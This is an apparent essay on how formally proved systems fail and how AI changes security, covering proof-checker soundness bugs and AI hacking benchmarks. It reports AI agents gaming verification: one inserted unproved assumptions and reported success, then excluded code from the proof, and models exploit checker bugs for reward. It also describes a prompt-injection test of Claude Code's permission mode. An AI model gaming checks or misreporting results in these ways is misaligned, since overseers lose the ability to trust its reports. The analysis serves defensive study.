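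The first argument is much weaker now that people accept proofs they have not read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, 850 times as long as the imaginary proof of 1979. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later. They ran several independent proof checkers in case one had a bug, and correctness proofs already existed for two of them.

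The communities also certified the statement of the theorem, and that work still needs human readers. It is relatively easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and mathematicians have studied it since 1859. The 26,000 trusted lines in the Signal project have no such history. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument about proofs therefore still applies to specifications, which become reliable only as people read them, use them and find mistakes in them.

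Their point about changing programs is weaker now that AI agents can repair a proof when the code changes. Ho and colleagues report that agents have taken over much of this work.

Fetzer's distinction still holds, and researchers on both sides of the old dispute would probably accept it today. Heiser's list of assumptions is largely a list of ways a real computer may differ from the model. The bug in the official description of RISC-V shows how such a model can be wrong. The seL4 developers still run hundreds of tests after each change to the code. Some check whether real hardware behaves as the proofs assume, and others check whether the specification describes the kernel users expect.

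## How proved systems have failed

Most failures of proved systems would fit on a list like Heiser's. Usually the mathematics was right, and the flaw lay in the property chosen for proof, in a machine that behaved differently from its model, or in software the proof did not cover. In 2026, people working with AI models also found flaws in the programs that check proofs. These flaws can be worse, because a faulty checker may accept a proof of anything.

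### Proofs of the wrong property

WPA2 protected nearly all Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a laptop joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues proved that outsiders cannot learn this key and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack that let outsiders decrypt traffic even though both results still held.

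When the third message arrives, the laptop sends the fourth and then installs the key. It encrypts each packet by adding digits that it calculates from the key and a packet counter. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point repeats the third. The standard then allowed the laptop to reinstall the key, which restarted the counter, so the laptop encrypted new packets with digits it had already used. An attacker within radio range could cause this reuse, the same mistake that had exposed Soviet traffic in Venona, just by blocking the fourth message.

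The 2005 proof did not model the laptop installing the key, so it did not rule out a second installation. The attack was worst on some Linux and Android devices. Their software erased its copy of the key after installing it, so the second installation installed an all-zero key. Manufacturers issued updates that refuse to install a key already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues proved the repaired protocol secure in a model that includes the counters.

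AI agents now leave similar gaps. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proofs. The proof tool confirmed all 49,280 facts it had to check, but tests found mistakes. One was in a program for SSH, the standard method of logging in to a remote computer. SSH calculates each session key by hashing four items in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The opening handshake worked anyway because it does not depend on that order, but the program failed to decrypt the first encrypted packet it exchanged with OpenSSH, an independently written SSH program.

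Another mistake was in FrodoKEM, where the agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number. This is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones, and the code passed the official tests for the smallest version. In both programs, the agents had proved only that the code runs without errors such as reading outside an array. That property is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the code calculates the right result.

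An assumption attached to a theorem can also hide a bug. Succinct Labs' SP1 Hypercube produces short mathematical proofs that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor. In October 2025 the company announced that it and a partner had verified 62 of the processor's instructions in Lean. One of these instructions jumps to an address by adding two numbers and changing the last binary digit of the sum to 0, so that 1,001 becomes 1,000. SP1 left out the change to the last digit and did not allow the jump when the sum was odd.

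Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* why the theorem about this instruction was still true. The theorem assumed that the sum was divisible by 4, and it covered only jumps that SP1 accepts, not those it wrongly refuses. The bug was discovered when SP1 failed 2 of 64 standard conformance tests. Compilers almost never produce the jumps that SP1 wrongly refused, so the practical harm was probably small.

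A specification can also contain an arithmetic mistake. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes one in CE Labs' specification of ML-KEM. The paper comes from one side of a bitter dispute, but anyone can check the calculation. Decrypting an ML-KEM message involves expanding shortened numbers back to their full range. When the shortened number is a single binary digit, the standard expands 0 to 0 and 1 to 1,665. CE Labs' specification expanded them to 832 and 2,496, because its author had copied a rounding constant from the function above.

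CE Labs' program was correct but its specification was wrong, so no valid proof could have shown that the program met the specification. The mistake went uncaught from August 2024 because the build system accepted the proofs in that part of the library without checking them. A lemma elsewhere stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, fit into a single bit. Under its default settings, the build system accepted that lemma too, and the project's status page listed the file as fully verified.

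### Machines that differ from the model

In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed how to work out a private key by timing the computer that uses it. A simple RSA decryption program goes through the key's binary digits one by one and does an extra multiplication for each 1. The time a multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers being multiplied.

Suppose an attacker has timed a server on thousands of known messages and already knows the first 100 digits of its key. The attacker can repeat the server's calculation up to that point. To find the next digit, the attacker assumes it is 1, works out how long the extra multiplication would have taken for each message, and subtracts this from the measured time. If the digit is 1, this removes a source of variation, so the remaining times differ less from message to message. If it is 0, the attacker has subtracted numbers unrelated to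 the measurements, so the times differ more. If the total time has a variance of 500 units and each multiplication contributes 1, a right guess leaves 499 and a wrong one 501. With enough messages, the attacker can tell these apart and move on to the next digit.

Proofs that breaking an encryption scheme is as hard as reversing RSA remained correct, but they don't cover an attacker who can measure how long decryption takes. Kocher's defense was to multiply each message by a random number before using the key and cancel the effect afterward, so that an outsider doesn't know which numbers the computer is multiplying. Software makers were slow to adopt it. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh recovered a private key from a web server over a local network by timing its responses. OpenSSL, the server's encryption library, then turned the defense on by default.

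Philipp's agents, like Microsoft's engineers, looked for such leaks with separate tests, and a leak that those tests don't trigger would go unnoticed.

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploit the way processors save time by working ahead. Spectre could affect the program that sends a record in pieces and lowers any request that is too large. The processor may guess that a request is small enough and start copying before it has finished the comparison. If the guess was wrong, it discards the result, so the program's output is exactly what the proof describes. But the discarded work has already brought data into the cache, a small, fast memory. If the code uses a copied byte to choose where to read next, an attacker can time later reads to find out which location it used, and so learn the byte. Meltdown let a program on many Intel processors read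 the kernel's memory, because the processor fetched the data before it enforced the ban on reading it.

Spectre also got past checks on untrusted programs. Jann Horn, a security researcher at Google, wrote an extension that read the kernel's memory even though Linux's eBPF verifier had accepted it as safe. Linux developers then changed the kernel to keep array indexes in bounds even during speculative execution.

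The processor manuals had described the results of each instruction correctly, and seL4's developers had listed timing among the things their proof left out. Neither attack therefore contradicted the seL4 theorems, but anyone relying on the kernel for secrecy on an affected Intel processor was still exposed. The developers added an option that hides nearly all of the kernel's data while other programs run. In 2019 Heiser and colleagues published a design for preventing timing leaks between programs, in which the kernel clears the processor's caches when it switches between programs and gives each program its own share of any cache they use at once. They found that some processors had no instruction for clearing everything, so software alone could not close every leak. A proof about timing needs more guarantees from the processor's manufacturer than most manuals contain.

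### Code outside the proof

Csmith is a tool that writes random C programs. Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah compiled its programs with several compilers, ran them and looked for differences in the output. In 2011 they reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested had at some point crashed or silently produced wrong code.

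The verified compiler CompCert also had bugs at first, in parts that nobody had verified, including the stage that first reads the C program. Another problem came from CompCert's model of a PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. After the developers fixed these problems, the Utah group tested the new version for about six years of computer time and found no case of wrong code, which was true of no other compiler they tested. They had found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, which rearrange a program to make it faster. CompCert's developers had proved its middle stages correct.

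In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in three verified distributed systems, which keep data consistent across several computers even if some crash. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and disk, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols, the most intricate part of the systems.

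A similar case from 2026 is lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns it unchanged. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude searched the library for bugs over a weekend in April. The theorems and documentation had been removed so that Claude would not know the code was verified and give up early.

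Claude found a bug in the library's code for opening ZIP archives. No theorems had been proved about that code. A 156-byte file can have a stated content size of several exabytes, and the library crashed trying to reserve that much memory. Ordinary unzip software first compares the stated size with the size of the file.

A more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, much as *pos* + *len* did in the faulty length check. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but accepts far more. This kind of error can let an attacker overwrite a program's memory. When the post appeared, the bug affected every version of Lean up to then, and a fix was awaiting approval.

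The same search also produced the best evidence in lean-zip's favor. Sixteen programs ran the library on altered files 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the C code that Lean had generated from it. If the test files had been a random sample of all files, this would put the rate of such errors below about 1 in 35 million with 95 percent confidence. Attackers don't choose files at random, so that figure does not limit their chances of finding an error. But the search was clearly able to find bugs, since it found two in code that the proofs did not cover.

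The theorems may not be the only reason for this result. Lean checks every array access or requires a proof that the access is safe, so even an unverified Lean program should have few memory errors. Claude, still unaware of the theorems, attributed the result partly to Lean's type system. The CompCert study is better evidence that proof itself helps, because it compared verified and unverified compilers using the same kind of test and found a large difference.

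### False proofs that passed a checker

A proof checker must reject every false statement, because accepting one would let anyone prove all the others. If a checker accepts 0 = 1, anyone can multiply both sides by 495, add 5, and get 5 = 500. A proof that a pump never gives more than 5 units then also applies to a pump that gives 500. Most checkers use a small program called the kernel to make the final decision, so that a mistake anywhere else can't cause them to accept a false theorem.

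Researchers have used Claude to find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, which checked the proofs about xv6 and the 123 open-source libraries. One known flaw in that kernel concerned functions that never finish. In Rocq, a proof is a program that produces evidence. A function meant to return evidence for 0 = 1 could call itself forever and never produce any. Rocq therefore accepts a recursive function only if an input gets smaller with each call. Like a type checker, this test rejects some harmless programs to avoid accepting a bad one.

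But NVD's *CVE-2026-72703 Detail*, an official US record of the flaw, shows that the test overlooked some calls between functions defined together. If one function called another, which called back with a larger input, the kernel could treat the input as unchanged. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* credits the discovery to Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard. Rocq's *Changes in 9.2.0* (2026) lists a repair to this part of the kernel. The project, formerly named Coq, publishes a list of critical bugs found since version 8.0, with a section for unfixed ones.

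Lean's best-known failure involved the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar, whose company uses a rival checker that he helped write, published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

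The fake disproof exploited a different bug in each checker. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes the official account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. The kernel did not check one part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda checked that part but did not compare a name inside one kind of expression. The disproof contained an expression of that kind in the part the kernel did not check.

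On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the Lean team posted a fix an hour later. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

It was one of several kernel bugs that year:

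| Repaired in 2026 | Found by | What went wrong | Whether another check caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The kernel allowed a stray variable in one kind of definition | Yes, the recommended procedure was unaffected |
| July 28 | Ramana Kumar, with AI | The kernel skipped part of a definition | Only an up-to-date nanoda |
| September 14 | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | An answer depended on which questions came before it | Yes, nanoda |
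| September 14 | Selsam, as above | The kernel skipped a check when it could not settle a term's type | Not nanoda, which accepted the same false proof |
| September 14 | Selsam, as above | A 32-bit counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Checkers not built on Lean's runtime were unaffected |

The recommended procedure uses a tool called comparator. It runs an untrusted proof in a sandbox, exports the result as plain data, compares the theorem with a trusted copy, and has the kernel check the proof again. Lean (2026) explains that the bug repaired on July 22 could be exploited only by a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and that such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The Collatz bug also affected people who used comparator, as Lean (2026) warned in the notes for the July 28 release. Lean (2026) describes another such bug in its August notes and says that the problem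 remains "unless external checkers like nanoda are used as well".

A false proof can also avoid the kernel. Lean lets users run compiled code and accept its answer as fact, which saves time but requires trusting the compiler. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a function that extracts part of a text. Given an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two results "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed in a few lines, compared with 13 million in Anthropic's genuine formal proof. Asking Lean to list the false proof's assumptions would have revealed that it relied on the compiler. The developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

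### When the author gains from a bug

None of the three bugs repaired in September could affect someone writing an ordinary proof. They required a deliberately constructed input and matter only when someone checks a proof from an untrusted source (Lean, 2026). Such bugs could stay in a kernel for years without harming anyone, as long as people writing proofs had no reason to look for them.

AI developers now train models by rewarding them for proofs that a checker accepts. A model earns the same reward for a sound proof as for one that exploits a bug in the checker, and if the theorem is false or very hard, exploiting a bug may be the only way to earn it. A model can do this without hostile intentions. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes de Moura's comment that "This is going to keep happening" because AI models are so good at exploiting such bugs.

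There is usually an easier way to cheat than breaking the kernel. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some facts about its ML-KEM code, it inserted instructions telling the tool to assume them, and reported success. Philipp banned the practice. The agent then marked many pieces of code as outside the proof. Philipp could not ban that mark because some code, such as code for network connections, legitimately needs it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in a group of AI research agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. The kernel worked correctly when it accepted those proofs, since it checks only that a theorem follows from the definitions, whatever they mean.

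A bug in the software around the kernel can have the same effect. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes one in older versions of Lean, where a command that searches for a suitable theorem could report success even though the kernel had never checked a proof. A training program that counted these reports as proofs would teach a model to use that command.

Many security tools check whether an attack exists by using a solver, a program that searches automatically for solutions to logical formulas. If the solver finds an attack, it can show the attack for anyone to confirm, but if it reports that none exists, there is no example to check. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found errors in five solvers and three proof checkers. Four of the solvers, including the widely used z3, sometimes reported that no solution existed when one did.

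### What more checkers restore

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for writing Lean's kernel in several programming languages, that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. This is true of honest mistakes, since if each of two independent checkers would miss one in a million, both would miss the same one only once in a trillion.

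An author who looks for bugs can write one proof that exploits a different bug in each checker, as the Collatz disproof did. This can work whenever every checker has a bug that the author can find. If two independent checkers each have a 20 percent chance of containing such a bug, the chance that both do is 4 percent, far more than one in a trillion. A third such checker would reduce it to 0.8 percent. Adding checkers still helps, but much less than it does against honest mistakes.

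The checkers are also not fully independent. One of the September bugs fooled both Lean's kernel and nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the bug behind the Collatz disproof because its developers had copied the official kernel's method for that kind of definition. Software engineers have known about this problem since at least 1986, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave one specification to 27 programmers and ran each program on a million tests. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

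Lean's developers have also collected files that every checker must reject. One of them, *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, contains a faulty rule for reasoning about whole numbers. A careless checker might compare the file's rules with themselves, find a match, and accept a contradiction. Such tests catch known tricks, and the AI searches that found the bugs of 2026 add new ones. The September release also added checks to limit the damage from undiscovered bugs. It requires a newer version of an outside library for arithmetic on large numbers, since errors in older versions could make Lean accept false results.

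Another remedy is to prove the checker correct, as the lean4lean project aims to do. Philipp's agents built verified checkers for the evidence that solvers supply with their answers, usually two for each kind. In tests with planted faults, these checkers stopped every attack, while the unverified tools around them failed in six places, which Philipp then repaired. The proof of one early checker was so narrow that someone could swap the commands for reporting success and failure, and the program still passed verification, although it now printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof.

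Every proof about a checker needs a checker too, so some trust always remains. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) works out how much trust a safety theorem requires. If a program deletes a file at step 1,000, anyone can prove this by listing the 1,000 steps. If the rules of logic also allowed a proof that the program never deletes a file, they would allow a contradiction. So if the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, any proof that a program never deletes a file must be right. Some other kinds of theorem need a stronger assumption than consistency. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, and the kernel is a program that might not follow the rules. The paper's three remedies are a second checker, a proof about the kernel in another system, and a kernel small enough for people to read.

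People disagree about whether this will be enough. In September 2026, two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, announced a $256 bet in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof of something significant passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean users who examine it take 48 hours or more to discover the flaw. He expects training to produce models that cheat, and notes that some attacks exploit the physics of the chip, which no proof about software would detect.

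Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he is relying on people to investigate. Comparator reduces a suspicious proof to a file of plain data that can't run any code, which experts can examine with as many tools as they like. A forged proof that the kernel accepts may fail elsewhere. For instance, when someone wrote out the Collatz disproof's faulty definition as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejected it before it reached the kernel. Thomas worries more about a small trick hidden in a very large proof, since a model can easily write 100 million lines.

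## What tests and attacks show as attackers improve

Engineers have to attack a finished system to learn about the parts that a proof leaves out, as DARPA's teams did with the helicopter. Nobody has verified most software, so tests and attacks are the only evidence of how secure it is. One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but failed attacks are harder to interpret because the result depends heavily on who was attacking and how hard they tried.

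### What a clean test record is worth

If a program handles 3,000 randomly chosen inputs correctly, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. A program that failed on 0.1 percent of inputs would have a chance of 0.999 to the power 3,000, or just under 5 percent, of handling them all correctly. For any large test with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the right bound.

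As with the search for bugs in lean-zip, the bound doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose inputs at random. If a program fails on one input in a quintillion, 3,000 random inputs will almost certainly miss it, and so will three billion. An attacker who identifies that input by reading the code can trigger the failure on the first try.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's permission. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Anthropic hired an outside firm to test this mode against prompt injection, in which text that an AI system reads, such as a web page, steers it into doing something its user never asked for. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attacks worked. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed his own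 attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small number of attempts.

Counting only the 72 scenarios puts the success rate below about 4 percent. Treating all 720 runs as independent would lower that bound to about 0.4 percent, but ten runs of one scenario are largely the same test repeated. The bound covers only attacks like those on the firm's list. Rehberger's attack wasn't on the list, so his result doesn't contradict the firm's.

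### Why nobody can observe security

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that there is "no observation that allows us to declare an arbitrary system or technique secure". A network with no recorded break-ins may have no weaknesses, a weakness nobody has found yet, or an intruder nobody has noticed, and its owner sees the same thing in each case.

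Herley's main concern is how this affects security advice. Suppose an expert tells a company that it will be insecure unless its staff change their passwords every 90 days. To refute this, someone would have to find a secure company that doesn't do so, and nobody can prove that a company is secure. The claim that changing passwords every 90 days is enough, however, is refuted as soon as a company that follows the rule gets hacked. Evidence can therefore add precautions to the list but can't remove any. Herley concludes that mistakes accumulate and that experts have no systematic way to rank precautions.

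His argument is about observation, so it does not apply to theorems, but it does apply to the claim that a real system matches the model in a theorem.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more optimistic. It argues that security claims should improve as scientific theories do through refutation, in Karl Popper's account, and as mathematical theorems do through proofs and counterexamples, in Imre Lakatos's. The Wi-Fi attack of 2017 fits this description, since it led to a proof that includes the packet counters. But a long record of survival is weaker evidence for a firewall than for a theory of gravity, because attackers, unlike planets, search for the conditions under which a defense fails.

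A security claim is easier to test when it names the attacker's resources. For example, a company can hire several teams, give each $10,000 and two weeks, and see whether any of them can read its payroll file. If they all fail, that is some evidence that similar teams would fail too. The tests no longer support the claim once $10,000 buys a better attacker, as happened in 2026.

### From April to December

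The UK government's AI Security Institute measures the hacking ability of AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

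Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier version and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, since a model that succeeds 45 percent of the time could easily get either score.

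The next range, Zero Energy, was much harder. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a security company, and gave it stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, a report in Spanish that relies on another outlet's summary, the reviewers found no complete route to the goal of gaining control of the fictional company's research computers. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* recounts that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would reach that goal. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models released that year had reached it.

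| Reported | Range | Model | Runs completed | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
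| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78 percent on this particular network, at 95 percent confidence.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several test conditions that favored the attackers. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to alarms. One Windows defense was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal servers from the start, though without passwords. The results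 therefore show little about breaking in from outside, but real networks contain similar mistakes, and AISI's own review had missed this one.

Peter Haigh, a senior official at the NCSC, cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a competent security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some British company networks on their own.

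Other measurements also show AI models getting better at attacks, with limits. In September, Irregular, a company that tests AI models against real software and hardware, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rates rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that later models surpassed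 that projection as well.

Haigh advised treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He expects models that anyone can download to match the two Astra models during 2027, and no company will be able to monitor or switch off the downloaded copies.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders have the same tools. In April 2026, Anthropic's program Project Glasswing gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in total. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 400 of them.

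Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. It reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's staff, examined 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real and agreed with the serious rating for 1,094. One real flaw, in an encryption library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website.

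Repairs came more slowly. By May 22, open-source developers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said that the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had barely begun and that some developers make repairs without announcing them. But it also acknowledged that many of the volunteer maintainers were overloaded, and that some had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier calls it a "big problem" that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust its figures.

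In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger. By September, Anthropic's total had reached 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger. Developers had fixed 202 of those, while Anthropic's dashboard put the number fixed at 421. Anthropic had withdrawn 245, which made Garrity doubt the high rate of confirmed flaws. A withdrawal doesn't always mean a false alarm, since someone else may have already reported the flaw. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a project's developers, Claude called 91.5 percent serious and the developers 51.3 percent.

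These corrections lower the numbers, but even if half the ratings are too high, one model found more serious flaws in a few months than the software's maintainers could fix in that time. Until a flaw is fixed, anyone whose model can find it can try to exploit it.

The PHP flaws of October show how little time defenders can have to install fixes. On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported them after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.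 By October 26, SC Media UK reported, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks.

### Whether the flaws can run out

Some defenders welcome the discovery of so many flaws, because a program of fixed size contains a finite number of them and each repair leaves fewer for attackers. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to eventually let developers catch flaws before release and make software far safer, but it describes the period until then as dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", an advantage that may not last.

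Older evidence suggests that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities in a program can shrink as people find them. In 2006 Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied 7.5 years of reports about OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take particular care over security. Of 140 vulnerabilities, 62 percent had been in the code since the start of the study, and reports of these older vulnerabilities became less frequent over time. Finding the first half of them took more than two and a half years. Eric Rescorla, who had looked at a wider range of software a little earlier, found no clear sign that the supply was shrinking.

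Fixing nearly all of a program's serious flaws may not stop a strong attacker. Suppose a program has 1,000 such flaws and its developers fix 99 percent of them, leaving ten. An attacker with a 1 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw has about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one. A better attacker, with a 30 percent chance of finding each, has about a 97 percent chance.

That calculation assumes the two sides search independently, which is too pessimistic if they use similar models. The ten remaining flaws would then be ones such models tend to miss, so the attacker's model would probably miss them too. There is some evidence that searches overlap, as Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

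A more capable model can find flaws that an earlier one missed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of them were presumably already in Firefox 148. Once Mozilla had fixed the first batch, someone with only the older model might have thought Firefox 148 had few vulnerabilities left. Security depends on the set of flaws the best attacker can find, and that set grew more than tenfold between two models from the same company.

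Software also keeps changing, and new code brings new flaws. The stock of flaws can run out only if developers remove flaws faster than they add them and have tools at least as good as the attackers'. Machine-checked proofs would help, because they can rule out even flaws that no existing model can find.

### Locks, police and backups

People who run real systems have seldom expected to remove every flaw. In *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), Lampson, who posed the confinement problem, compared their approach to home security. A determined burglar can get past ordinary house locks, but burglary is still fairly rare because the locks make it inconvenient and the police make it risky. Lampson thought computer security should likewise aim to make break-ins rare enough to tolerate without interfering much in daily life. Stronger protection exists, but people don't buy it because the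 danger usually seems small and the protection is a nuisance.

Suppose a house contains $2,000 in cash, and a burglar has a 10 percent chance of going to prison, which the burglar would pay $50,000 to avoid. The average gain is $1,800 and the average loss is $5,000, so the burglary isn't worthwhile even if the lock takes one minute to open. Without the police, the lock would have to be very good to deter the burglar. A company is in the same position if its attackers work for a foreign government or live in a country that won't prosecute them.

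Defenders then have to rely on the cost of an attack to deter attackers, and AI is lowering that cost. Suppose a company's research is worth $20,000 to a competitor, but hiring people who can steal it costs $50,000. The theft isn't worth attempting. If a model can do the job for a few hundred dollars, the same network, with the same defenses, becomes a target. AISI's median of $168 isn't the full cost, since a criminal would also have to get around the model's safeguards and find a way into the network, but those costs may fall too.

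Faster attacks give defenders less time to detect them. Suppose a security team has a 5 percent chance in each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting them out. An attack that lasts 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would succeed 11 percent of the time. The success rate would rise to 45 percent at GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours and 76 percent at its fastest time. Defenders have to respond faster to keep up, so the NCSC tells organizations to monitor exposed systems continuously, patch them within hours, and disconnect old internet-facing systems that they can't patch or monitor. Haigh said that attacks like those in the test would be detectable, but that this helps only if someone reacts in time.

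Recovery limits the damage when other defenses fail. A hospital with tested backups can restore records that an intruder deleted, but it can't take back records that the intruder copied. Recovery therefore does little for an organization whose main fear is theft.

### RAND's attempt to specify the strongest attacker

Anyone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model, and the company that trained it can't take it back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND, tries to specify how much protection weights need. It defines five grades of attacker. A system has security level 3, for example, if it can probably stop attackers of the third grade.

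| Grade | Attacker | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
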